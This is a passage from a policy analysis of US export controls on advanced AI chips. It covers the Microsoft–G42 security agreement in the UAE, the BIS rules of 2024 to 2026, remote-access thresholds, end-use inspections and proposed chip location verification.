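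The main host is G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the UAE's national security adviser. G42's companies include Core42, which sells cloud computing, and Khazna, which builds data centres. In 2024 a committee of the US House of Representatives found that G42 had extensive ties to Chinese companies involved in surveillance and military research, according to Axios' *Advanced AI chips cleared for export to UAE under Microsoft deal*.

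G42 said it had sold its stakes in three Chinese technology companies in November 2023. It also told visiting American researchers that it had scrapped Chinese hardware worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion, including equipment from Huawei. The researchers describe their trip in *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Microsoft officials told them that Microsoft staff had watched the Huawei equipment being removed. Scrapping the hardware is some of the best evidence that G42 would accept a real financial loss to get American chips, although one of its representatives admitted that much of the hardware had already lost value. The share sales are weaker evidence, because Bloomberg reported that the stakes went to Lunate, an investment company that Sheikh Tahnoon also oversees.

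### The agreement between Microsoft and G42

In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake and that its president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board. G42 would move its data platform and other important systems to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The two companies also made a binding security agreement called the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. The American and Emirati governments advised on the text but are not parties to it.

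The agreement covers cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. Neither the embassy's page nor Microsoft's announcement sets out what G42 must do in practice, names an auditor or explains what would follow a breach. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether G42 would break the agreement by, for example, leaving a broken door sensor unrepaired for six months.

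CSIS cites a September 2024 report by Semafor, a news site, that the deal forbids G42 from using Microsoft's services or AI chips for surveillance. Semafor also reported that G42 must ask Microsoft before sharing the technology with other governments or militaries, and that contractors for the US Defense Department audit the data centres Microsoft operates and look for weaknesses that China could exploit. If so, people from outside both companies have tested the security, which would be better evidence than a list of controls. But the account gives no results and is too old to show whether the audits continue.

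One advantage of a contract over a licence condition is that it can survive a change in export rules. Microsoft also has ways to enforce its agreement with G42, since it sits on G42's board and runs a cloud service that G42 depends on. But Microsoft has $1.5 billion invested in G42 and hopes to sell cloud services with it across the Middle East, Central Asia and Africa, so it has reasons to avoid a public dispute about security. Microsoft's announcement refers to the security of the companies' joint infrastructure, so the agreement may not cover data centres that G42 runs alone or with other partners.

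### The first chip licence

To send advanced AI chips to the UAE, an American exporter needed a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export controls. In September 2024 the US government approved a licence for a facility that Microsoft operates in the UAE. Its terms are known only from unnamed people who spoke to Axios, because Microsoft and the Commerce Department declined to comment.

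Microsoft had to deny access to anyone from a country under an American arms embargo, including China. It also had to keep out people under Treasury sanctions and those on the Entity List, which names foreign companies and individuals that face special export restrictions. For China, the ban extended to people in the country, the Chinese government and the staff of any organisation headquartered there. The licence also prohibited using the chips to train models for people from the embargoed countries.

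Some of these terms had little to do with physical access. Someone in China could rent the chips in Abu Dhabi over a network, so Microsoft would have to check customers' accounts as well as visitors' passports. The training ban was even harder to enforce, because Microsoft would need some idea of what each customer was computing.

The licence made Microsoft, an American company, responsible for compliance. Microsoft has offices, contracts and executives subject to American law, so the US government had more ways to enforce the company's duties than NNSA had with a foreign port. But the terms depended on the licence and applied only to the site it covered.

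### Who builds, runs and guards the sites

Khazna builds the data centres that Microsoft uses. When CSIS visited in 2024, Khazna was working on three for Microsoft, two of 30 megawatts and one of 100. CSIS estimated that they would hold 80,000 to 90,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, then a standard chip for AI.

Stargate UAE is a much larger project, a data centre of 1 gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) within a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank are partners in building it. At full capacity, the campus could use electricity equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). El Colombiano reported in *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial?* that builders had nearly finished the first 200 megawatts of Stargate in October 2026. The UAE Embassy says the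 campus is built and operated with American companies and G42, but does not say which of them is responsible for security.

More is known about the division of work at other sites. The table draws on the Axios and CSIS accounts, G42's statements in Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025), and a BIS rule from July 2026.

| Task | Who does it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping barred people and customers away from the Microsoft-run site | Microsoft | Reported terms of the 2024 licence |
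| Locks, staff screening and monitoring at G42's data centres | G42 | G42's own account |
| Checking the identity of G42's customers | G42 | G42 documents that CSIS saw |
| Encrypting sensitive data on the joint cloud service | Core42, using Microsoft technology | G42 executives' account |
| Testing Microsoft-run sites for weaknesses | US Defense Department contractors | One press report |
| Watching for smuggled chips | A BIS presence in the UAE, with local authorities | July 2026 rule |
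| Stopping missiles and drones | UAE armed forces | Inference |

The host, Core42, does much of the daily work and is still taking on more. In December 2026 it was promoting a cloud service that added its own monitoring and security controls to Azure and already served more than 47 Abu Dhabi government bodies, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE pushes sovereign AI as regulated sectors accelerate adoption* (2026).

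This arrangement may work well against a Chinese hacker or a dishonest technician. It is weaker against the host state, because G42's staff run the locks and monitoring, and G42's chairman is the UAE's national security adviser. The concern has some basis, since CSIS notes reports that G42 absorbed much of DarkMatter, a state-controlled company involved in covert surveillance of journalists and activists. An American company worried about the Emirati government would need its own staff on site, outside inspectors, or a technical barrier that the host could not remove, such as confidential computing.

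### What the CSIS researchers saw

In October 2024, four American researchers from CSIS, the research organisation RAND and the Carnegie Endowment toured a 21-megawatt data centre in the UAE that G42 and Khazna had built for Microsoft. They have published the most detailed outside account of security at one of these sites. The UAE government paid travel costs for some of the delegation, but not for the RAND staff, and had no say in the paper.

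G42 told the researchers it had voluntarily adopted more than 100 controls from a US National Institute of Standards and Technology catalogue, which covers matters such as access rights and staff vetting. The researchers thought the controls looked consistent with normal practice at American commercial data centres. They found no evidence against G42's claims but could not fully verify them. Against NNSA's seven elements, they saw good signs of organisation and written procedures but little evidence of performance testing. Visitors to a data centre can see physical measures such as locked cages, but not whether the software on the servers has been updated.

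They also doubted that matching American practice was enough. Commercial data centres mostly guard against ordinary cybercrime and privacy breaches, whereas a government that wanted model weights could devote far more money and skill to getting them. The paper cites RAND research showing that protecting weights would require much stronger security than AI companies or cloud providers had achieved anywhere, so the criticism applies to American data centres as much as Emirati ones.

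A G42 executive complained to the researchers that the cost of compliance was already driving customers to competitors with looser controls. He wanted Washington to standardise the requirements and apply them to companies worldwide. The complaint is plausible, although it served G42's interests.

Physical security is probably a small part of that cost. CSIS put construction of the 100-megawatt site at $272 million and the price of AI chips at $20 billion to $24 billion per gigawatt, or at least $2 billion for this site. Security consultants have said that advanced physical protection can take up to 5% of construction costs, which would be about $14 million here, less than 1% of the cost of the chips. G42 could easily pay for that, whereas a hospital in the cobalt programme might struggle to pay for an alarm. But strict checks on customers may send some of them elsewhere, so G42 will have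 a commercial reason to relax the checks if the rules stop requiring them.

### G42's account of its security

G42 described its security to Semafor in October 2025, when it was trying to persuade the Trump administration to let it buy chips. It said its measures exceeded its licence conditions. The company locks down its data centres, screens customers, workers and visitors, and does not allow Chinese nationals to work there. It buys hardware only from Western countries, to avoid giving China hidden access. It also keeps the computing equipment physically separate from the cooling systems and security cameras, so that a hacker who broke into a camera could not reach the servers.

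The data centres also record their activity in real time. An unusual rise in computing could suggest that a customer was training a very large model, which might raise security concerns. The training ban in the 2024 licence would have needed this kind of check. But G42 collects the records itself, and it had a strong interest in sounding careful during the negotiations.

G42 is piloting a newer system that could let American officials check for themselves, continuously, that only authorised customers are using its American chips. The system, which G42 calls a Common Operating Picture, uses cryptography to track the work done on the chips, down to the "tokens", or small pieces of text, that a model handles. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, has praised the system and described it as voluntary.

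If the system works, it would address the problem NNSA faced in Russia after 2014, when the agency could no longer see whether its equipment was in use. American officials would also notice if the data stopped arriving, much as an interrupted signal set off the alarms on Russia's lighthouse generators. They might not notice chips that G42 had never connected to the system. The UAE Embassy gives no results from the pilot, and because the system is voluntary, G42 is free to end it.

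### The July 2026 rule

*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a BIS rule published in the Federal Register, took effect on 10 July 2026. It removed the UAE from two groups of countries that face extra restrictions because of concerns about missiles and chemical or biological weapons, and added it to Country Group A:5, alongside America's closest partners in export control. BIS's stated reasons included the UAE's help in the war with Iran and its work on controlling sensitive trade.

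Exporters still need a licence to sell advanced chips to companies in the UAE unless the recipient and all end users are on an approved list. The list includes UAE government agencies and eight American companies, among them Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and Amazon, along with their subsidiaries. G42 and Core42 are also on it, but only for 270 days, until 6 April 2027. These were the terms in July, before a further American rule on AI chips in November.

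For G42, the July rule is the nearest equivalent to a handover. BIS used to decide on licences for chips going to G42 and could attach security conditions to each one. Exporters can now ship them without applying for a licence. NNSA's detection programme eventually required hosts to show that they could run and maintain their equipment before it handed over responsibility, but the BIS rule includes no assessment of G42's data centres and sets no security standard for the companies on the list. General American restrictions on certain users and uses still apply, so approval does not allow G42 to supply a blacklisted Chinese company.

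*The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, a 2026 Just Security article critical of the rule, concludes that the security conditions on earlier shipments, including limits on remote access from China, no longer apply. BIS did not discuss those conditions in the rule, so this is an interpretation of its legal effect. If it is correct, the conditions were repealed, which is one of the five kinds of lapse described earlier. G42 may have kept every control, but for its own chips it would be doing so by choice or under private contracts.

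### What happens on 6 April 2027

G42 and Core42 lose their approval automatically on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise. BIS offered them two ways to keep it, to "become U.S. companies" or to apply again. The Commerce Secretary would have to decide on an application within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser, and BIS would then have five days to announce the result. To avoid a gap, G42 would need to apply by about the start of March.

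BIS did not say what counts as a US company. G42 might qualify just by registering in an American state, or it might have to sell a majority of its shares to Americans or put the most sensitive parts of its business under a separate American board. Export control experts could not say which would be enough, according to EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026). Bloomberg reported in September that G42 had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake.

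American ownership would give the US government more oversight, but it could damage G42's business. G42 sells "sovereign AI", which promises foreign governments control over their own data. American law can require US companies to hand over data wherever they store it, so some of those customers might leave. June Park, a political economist, told EnterpriseAM that Abu Dhabi was more likely to try to keep its present status than to restructure G42.

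Renewal depends at most loosely on continued security. The Federal Register text mentions an applicant's "compliance capabilities and track record", but only in a passage about a separate licence exception for military and other sensitive goods, which G42 and Core42 are not approved to use. The passage on AI chips refers to the same application procedure without listing criteria. A legal summary on Mondaq, a site that publishes articles by law firms, treats the compliance record as a criterion for all commercial applicants in the UAE. That reading is reasonable, and officials would probably consider the record anyway, but they have no published standard for judging it, and the rule does not require G42 to submit an audit. If G42 became an American company instead, the rule would not require a security review.

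A renewal may depend more on relations between the US and Emirati governments than on the locks and software at a data centre. The UAE has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, and EnterpriseAM suggests that Washington may want to use the deadline as leverage or to gain a stake in G42. Democratic lawmakers have also asked whether a $500 million Emirati purchase of shares in the Trump family's cryptocurrency company influenced chip approvals.

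Expiry would also be a weak penalty for poor security. New shipments to G42 would then need a licence, but the rule has no procedure for recovering or switching off chips that had already arrived, so the arrangement fails open in the sense used earlier. The threat of expiry is useful mainly while G42 still wants more chips.

### How many chips have arrived

The number of advanced chips delivered to G42 is unclear, but the approvals were small compared with its plans. In October 2025 the United States approved exports to the UAE for American companies only. The following month it authorised G42 to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, although G42 had earlier sought 100,000 a year. According to Just Security, 35,000 is enough for a data centre of about 100 megawatts. At that rate, Stargate UAE would need about 350,000 chips to reach 1 gigawatt, though some would presumably go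 to its American partners under their own approvals.

Delivery took at least several more months. Broadband Breakfast's *Experts Weigh Risks of U.S.-Gulf Alliances in Global AI Race* (2026) reports that Georgia Adamson, one of the researchers on the CSIS trip, said on 6 May 2026 that none of the promised chips had arrived. Later that month or at about the same time, the UAE's ambassador in Washington announced that the first batch had arrived, but he gave no number. Just Security's critics wrote in July that only this first batch had reached G42 before the rule changed.

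The 35,000 figure is no longer an upper limit, because G42 can now import chips without a licence. It also excludes the chips at Microsoft's own site. The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026) still compared it in December with a new approval of 300,000 chips for Qatar, but both figures are for approved chips, not delivered ones.

The late deliveries also limit the evidence about security. The CSIS researchers visited at least 18 months before G42 received its first batch of these chips, and they saw a site that G42 had built for Microsoft. Their findings may not apply to a large cluster that G42 owns and operates.

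### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

In March 2026, soon after the war with Iran began, Iranian attacks hit two of Amazon Web Services' (AWS) facilities in the UAE. The attacks damaged two of the cloud business's "zones", groups of data centres meant to keep working when another zone fails. Iran also struck an Amazon data centre in Bahrain. Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps claimed the site had helped supply the American military with intelligence, and it threatened Stargate UAE in a video.

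In September AWS said that it could not restore access to data and other resources that customers had kept only in one of the UAE zones, according to EnterpriseAM. Customers with usable copies elsewhere were better off. The earlier calculation of a detector chain's availability assumed that the parts failed independently, and cloud companies make a similar assumption when they spread data across zones. Power cuts and fires usually affect one site at a time, but a war can damage several in the same city or country.

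A copy of the data abroad would be safer from missiles, but security and privacy rules can make keeping one difficult. UAE law generally requires health data to stay in the country, for example. One possible solution is a "digital embassy", a store of government data in another country that remains under the owner's control. Estonia has kept copies of important databases in Luxembourg since 2019, and Luxembourg's officials cannot enter the data centre without Estonia's approval. No Gulf state has such an arrangement yet. Jesse Marks, a consultant, told EnterpriseAM that a digital embassy was a lot to ask of a host country, which would have to accept sensitive computing it could not inspect.

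The attacks provide strong evidence about availability but almost none about theft. A missile can destroy a server without giving anyone a copy of the weights on it, and the accounts of the strikes do not mention stolen data or chips. The strikes also do not show that G42's controls would have failed, because the buildings were Amazon's. A thief might be able to exploit emergency repairs, when unfamiliar contractors would be moving damaged equipment, but this is speculation.

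Protecting data centres against missiles could make theft harder to prevent. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report that the UAE is replacing the single campus near Abu Dhabi with a network of smaller, hardened sites. An attack on one site would do less damage, but every site needs its own guards, locks and screened staff, and American inspectors would have more places to visit. Ukraine made the opposite choice when it gathered its strontium generators in one store.

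### The case for and against the arrangement

The most forceful argument for the arrangement came from Microsoft executives, who told the CSIS researchers that if American companies had refused to work with G42, Chinese companies would have supplied the UAE instead, and the United States would have had no say over security there. They also argued that once the UAE had built its systems around Microsoft's cloud, switching to Huawei would be expensive. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a think tank, likewise sees the American and Gulf companies as locked in to each other. On this view, G42 will protect American technology because its future depends on getting more of it.

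G42's removal of Huawei equipment and its offer to let American officials monitor its chips support this argument. In *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*, Combs (2026) reported that Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, goes further and expects the UAE's new status to strengthen AI security. But Microsoft and Core42 profit from the arrangement, and the CSIS researchers were sceptical that the cloud would tie G42 firmly to one supplier. G42 told them it wanted its software to run on many kinds of chip, but the other suppliers it named were also American, so it would still need Washington's approval.

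The critics in Just Security object mainly that Washington gave up its control over chips and received no visible security commitments in return. They say the US government now has less information about the data centres and less legal authority to protect model weights or to stop Chinese customers from using the chips remotely. They also argue that the rule encourages companies to build important infrastructure within range of Iranian missiles. They accept that the Gulf offers cheap energy and that there is a case for working with it. They argue that the risk has increased, but do not report any theft or diversion from G42.

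The critics have a stronger case about the July rule, because it weakened an incentive that supporters of the arrangement rely on. While G42 needed a licence for its chips, it had to satisfy American officials before it could buy more. It now has to do so only once, by April 2027, and BIS has not said whether a renewed approval would have an end date. BIS could still make the renewal a real test by asking G42 for recent audit results and data from the Common Operating Picture before deciding whether to grant it.

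## US conditions on exported AI chips

The approvals for G42 are part of wider US rules on AI chips, which have changed several times since 2024. In October 2024 and again in January 2025, BIS set security standards for foreign data centres that wanted large numbers of American chips. It stopped enforcing the second set before any company had to comply, and in November 2026 it formally removed both. It did so because a new administration changed the policy, so better maintenance or bigger budgets at the data centres would not have kept the standards in place.

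### The 2024 programme for approved data centres

BIS had long run a "validated end-user" programme, which let approved foreign companies receive certain controlled goods without a separate licence for each shipment. It opened the programme to data centres in autumn 2024, as Nixon Peabody's *New data center validated end user authorization* (2024) explains. Data centres in China and other countries under an American arms embargo could not apply. Each approval covered named items at a named address, so a company could not use it to supply a second site.

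BIS asked much more of these applicants than it later asked of G42. They might have to describe their customers, security measures and compliance procedures, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024). The host country's government also had to assure the US government that the technology would be "safe and secure". Approved data centres had to send reports to BIS and allow inspections by American officials. A committee from the State, Defense, Energy and Commerce departments decided whom to approve, and BIS said it could remove companies from the list.

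Unlike the Russian nuclear sites, a data centre that wanted more chips would have had a commercial reason to keep letting inspectors in. But removing it from the list would only have stopped new shipments, and the chips it already had would have kept running.

It kept its original form for about three and a half months.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

A week before President Biden left office in January 2025, his administration issued a much broader rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, with exceptions that depended on the destination. Companies from 18 close partners, such as Japan and the United Kingdom, could generally keep buying once they certified that they would follow certain terms. The strict limits on China and other embargoed countries stayed in place.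 Most other countries received a national allowance of computing power for 2025 to 2027. This group included India, Israel, Poland and the UAE, according to Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025).

A company in the middle group could get more chips if BIS approved it under a revised version of the 2024 programme. Hughes Hubbard & Reed calculated that approval would give the company access to more than six times the computing power otherwise available to its entire country. In return, the company had to agree to "concrete, verifiable, and robust security measures". These included meeting FedRAMP High, the US government's standard for cloud companies that handle its most sensitive unclassified data. The rule therefore offered hosts a large commercial reward for good security, which terminal operators in Panama did not have for scanning more containers.

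The rule also created the first American export control on model weights. It covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ mathematical operations, or a hundred million billion billion. BIS explained how to count them with a simple model, which needs about six operations for each weight and each piece of training data:

training operations = 6 × number of weights × pieces of training data.

By this formula, a model with 500 billion weights would reach the threshold after training on about 33 trillion pieces of text. The control did not apply to models whose weights anyone could download. It also exempted models no more capable than the best of these, because a thief would gain little by stealing one.

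BIS was concerned that a thief who copied a model's weights could send them anywhere in the world instantly. It wanted companies to store the most advanced American models abroad only under strict security conditions. People in other countries could still use the models through an app or website, since that does not give them the weights.

### Repeal in two stages

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule, and until January 2026 to meet three of its security conditions. In a press release published on 12 and 13 May 2025, the Commerce Department called the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and said it had told its staff not to enforce it. No data centre had to meet the standards. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* points out that older controls remained, including lic

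ence requirements for chips going to most of the Middle East and to companies headquartered in China, wherever those companies are located.

The rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for another 18 months. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether Commerce should have submitted its announcement to Congress. GAO concluded that it should have in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, a legal decision from May 2026. Commerce had argued that the press release was only a first step towards repeal. GAO agreed that the repeal was unfinished, but found that the order not to enforce the rule was final and applied to everyone. GAO also noted that the rule was still legally in effect, but Commerce did not resume enforcement.

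In guidance dated 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) added that "bona fide operators" of data centres could keep using and servicing their chips until further notice. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) noted that the guidance did not define the term.

BIS formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, along with the control on model weights and the programme for approved data centres. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) describes this as largely a formality, because BIS had not been enforcing the rule. But an administration that wanted the security standards back would now have to write a new rule, whereas before the repeal it could have told its staff to start enforcing the existing one.

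### The November 2026 rule

The repeal was part of a new rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors". It addresses a gap in the older controls, which restricted chip shipments to Chinese companies but mostly let them rent the same chips abroad. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an Institute for Progress estimate that remote access could account for a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026.

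An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to a company from a restricted country. The restricted countries are China, Macau and 23 others, including Russia and Iran. A company counts as being from a restricted country if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered there, so a Chinese firm cannot avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. The rule also covers a customer from elsewhere that trains models for a Chinese company, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

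Exporters have to find out how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew about the prohibited use. Both the data centre and a supplier such as Nvidia therefore have a strong reason to make sure this information is provided, at least before the sale.

The rule can also apply after delivery. If a data centre in Norway bought chips for local customers and later rented a large share to a Chinese company, BIS would treat the change as a new transfer that needed its permission. The duty to get permission falls on whoever holds the chips, even if that company had no part in importing them. There is no exception for data centres run by American companies, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

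The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. American companies can still receive chips there without a licence if the supplier reports to BIS every month. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists what the reports must contain, including the companies involved, the final destination, the product, the quantity and the date. The reports cover where the chips were going, but not how well anyone guards them once they arrive.

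Data centres that already provide large amounts of computing power to companies from restricted countries have 90 days to get a licence, which gives them until 17 February 2027, counting from 19 November. Those that carry on without one face "future export restrictions". Legal 500 says it is unclear what happens to a data centre whose application is still pending or has been refused when the 90 days end. As with G42's expiring approval, the threat matters most to a host that still needs more chips.

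The rule also partly addresses criticism of the July 2026 change for the UAE. Legal 500 notes that approvals such as G42's do not override the new restriction on Chinese customers.

### How many chips reach the threshold

BIS set the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", or TPP. It calculates the TPP of a chip as

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × length in bits of the numbers used.

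The 2 is there because each step consists of a multiplication and an addition. The most powerful version of Nvidia's H100 can perform about 494.5 trillion of these steps per second on 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 494.5 × 16, or 15,824. Dividing 12 million by 15,824 gives 758.3, so the 759th chip crosses the threshold. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) quotes TechCrunch's estimate of about 750.

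The new threshold of 759 H100s would fill about 95 servers of eight chips each. CSIS estimated that three data centres Khazna was building for Microsoft would hold at least 80,000 H100s, so a Chinese customer would need less than 1% of them to trigger the rule. Running at full speed, 759 H100s would take more than four years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the level at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights. The threshold is therefore well below what a company would need to train one of the largest models in a reasonable time. WilmerHale also calls it low, noting that the AI Diffusion Rule let companies export small orders more than twice that size without a licence.

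A customer could try to stay under the limit by renting 700 chips from each of ten data centres. BIS partly addressed this by adding together "linked" data centres that share work as a single system. Training one large model usually requires such links, but running a finished model for many users does not. A Chinese company could therefore still rent a lot of computing power for its chatbot from unconnected sites, unless BIS used its authority to require licences in individual cases.

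It is also not entirely clear whose computing power to count. Katten advises data centres to keep a total for each group of related customers, whereas WilmerHale describes the total as the access that companies covered by the rule receive at a site. A data centre could serve ten unrelated Chinese companies with 700 chips each if each customer has its own limit, but not if they share one.

### Legal and political weak points

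The November rule could be withdrawn, as the AI Diffusion Rule was, or a court could strike it down. BIS used to say that export controls did not cover renting out computing power, because the renter receives no goods, software or technology. It had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it clear authority over such services, but the bill has passed only the House and is not law. WilmerHale therefore doubts whether BIS has the authority to impose every part of the rule.

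BIS also has to interpret and enforce a rule it did not write. It announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." Nvidia had lobbied against limits on remote access, arguing that they would backfire on the United States, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026).

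### Which conditions protect the chips

A data centre that rejects every Chinese customer can still leave a server room unlocked, so the table separates duties to screen customers from duties to guard equipment.

One US rule applies to exports to China itself. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that BIS would refuse licences for certain chips, including Nvidia's H200. BIS said it would consider each case instead. The terms in the Federal Register require, among other things, that the recipient have security procedures and screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. An independent laboratory must also test the chips, but this happens before they leave the United States.

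| Rule | What the host must keep doing after delivery | Main purpose | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme for approved data centres, 2024 | Maintain security, report, accept inspections | Protect chips and control who uses them | Repealed |
| AI Diffusion Rule, standards for approved hosts | Meet set security standards | Protect chips and weights | Never enforced, repealed |
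| AI Diffusion Rule, control on weights | Follow the security conditions for storing them | Protect weights | Never enforced, repealed |
| Licences for H200-class chips to China, January 2026 | Keep security procedures, screen remote users | Mostly control who uses chips | In force |
| UAE approvals, July 2026 | No security standard | Control who receives chips | In force, until April 2027 for G42 |
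| Remote access rule, November 2026 | Check customers, ask before a restricted change of use | Control who uses chips | In force |
| Monthly reports, November 2026 | Nothing, since the supplier reports | Track where chips go | In force |

BIS repealed the three rules that did most to protect chips or weights. It can still write security terms into an individual licence, as it reportedly did for Microsoft's site in the UAE, but it usually keeps those terms confidential. The repealed standards would have been public and the same for every approved host.

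The chips keep working even if any of the conditions in the table is no longer met or enforced, for example because a host stops screening its customers or BIS stops asking for reports.

### Checking where chips have gone

BIS checks some exports through end-use checks, visits in which officials see whether the buyer exists, has the goods and is using them as promised. In the early 2020s it had around ten export control officers posted abroad and completed somewhat more than 1,000 checks a year. These covered every kind of controlled product, from aircraft parts to machine tools, so AI chips could get only a small share of the officers' time.

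An inspector can detect missing chips by checking a random sample. Suppose a data centre should have 10,000 chips but has secretly sold 200 of them, or 2%. If the inspector picks 50 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips, the chance of finding at least one missing is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. With 150 serial numbers, it rises to about 95%. A single visit could therefore be effective, as long as the inspector has a reliable list of serial numbers and chooses the sample. The monthly reports may not supply such a list, because National Law Review's description of their contents includes the type and number of chips but not individual serial numbers.

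To find out whether a restricted customer was renting the chips, an inspector would need the data centre's customer records and some way to confirm who really owned each customer. Counting the chips would not reveal this.

The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company with data centres in Malaysia, involves both problems. It bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years, according to The Tech Portal. At the prices CSIS used for the UAE, that would be enough for 200 to 240 megawatts of data centres. Megaspeed rents computing power to Chinese companies, and American officials suspect it of also sending chips to China. The company denies diverting any. Singapore's government confirmed in November 2026 that it had investigated Megaspeed over servers declared for Malaysia that might have gone elsewhere, according to Arab News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect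 access*.

These are suspicions, and nobody has published proof that Megaspeed diverted chips. A US criminal case provides firmer evidence of smuggling. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to illegally export at least $160 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. Prosecutors said some of the chips had gone to China with false labels. Such cases show that the controls can be evaded, but not how often, because court records leave out smugglers who were never caught.

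Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said publicly that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict exports to Megaspeed, and President Trump suggested that Commerce may have held back to avoid harming relations with China. If he was right, more inspectors would not have prevented the delay.

Some host governments are starting to collect their own information. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reported. Power records could help, since a data centre that claimed to run thousands of chips but used little power would be suspicious.

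### Location verification

A chip could also help to prove where it is. In one design, the manufacturer puts a secret digital key in each chip. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs the number with its key, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the delay sets an upper limit on the distance:

maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2.

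If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. It could be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres from Singapore, but not in Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away, because a congested network could delay the signal from a nearby chip.

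The method works only if the key stays secret. A smuggler who extracted it could leave a small computer in Malaysia to answer location checks for a chip in China. Even a perfect system would show only the chip's location, so it would not detect a Chinese customer renting a chip that had never left Malaysia.

If a chip stops replying to location checks, the exporter learns that something may be wrong, but the chip normally keeps working. The alarms on Russia's lighthouse generators had the same limitation. A chip may also fail to reply for an innocent reason, such as a data centre's policy of keeping sensitive computers off the internet.

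The Chip Security Act, a bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require some form of location verification for controlled AI chips. As introduced, it gave companies 180 days after the bill became law to add the feature, and it required exporters to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been moved or tampered with. In mid-November 2026, Arab News still listed chip tracking among the proposals before the Senate. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends in January 2027 must be reintroduced.

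The US government has reportedly used a simpler method in the meantime, hiding trackers in some shipments of AI chips. A tracker can show that a crate went to the wrong country, but a buyer who finds it can throw it away. A tracker also cannot show who uses the chips later.

### Chips that need renewed permission

Some researchers have proposed chips that stop working, or slow down sharply, unless their owner regularly renews a digital licence. Each licence would allow a set amount of time or computing, which a counter on the chip would track. When the allowance ran low, the data centre would apply for more. The exporter or a government agency would check that the chip was where it should be and that its owner was following the rules, then issue a digitally signed code. The chip would verify the signature and reset its counter. The code could be delivered by hand, so the system could work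 in a data centre without an internet connection.

This is the only measure in this section designed to fail closed, so a smuggler could use a stolen chip only until its licence ran out. If thefts happened on random days, that would take about 15 days on average with monthly licences and three to four days with weekly ones.

Shorter licences would also need more renewals, and each renewal could fail by accident. If one in 1,000 failed, a data centre would have about a 1.2% chance of at least one failure in a year with monthly licences, and about 5% with weekly ones. If the $2 billion of chips at Khazna's 100-megawatt site lost their value evenly over five years, each day that a failed renewal left them idle would waste about $1.1 million. A grace period would reduce this risk, but it would also give a thief more time.

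The designer would have to build a tamper-resistant counter and key into every chip, and someone would have to run the licensing office for years. These costs are hard to estimate until a manufacturer has mass-produced such a chip. The mechanism would also not cover chips already sold, unless a software update could add it securely.

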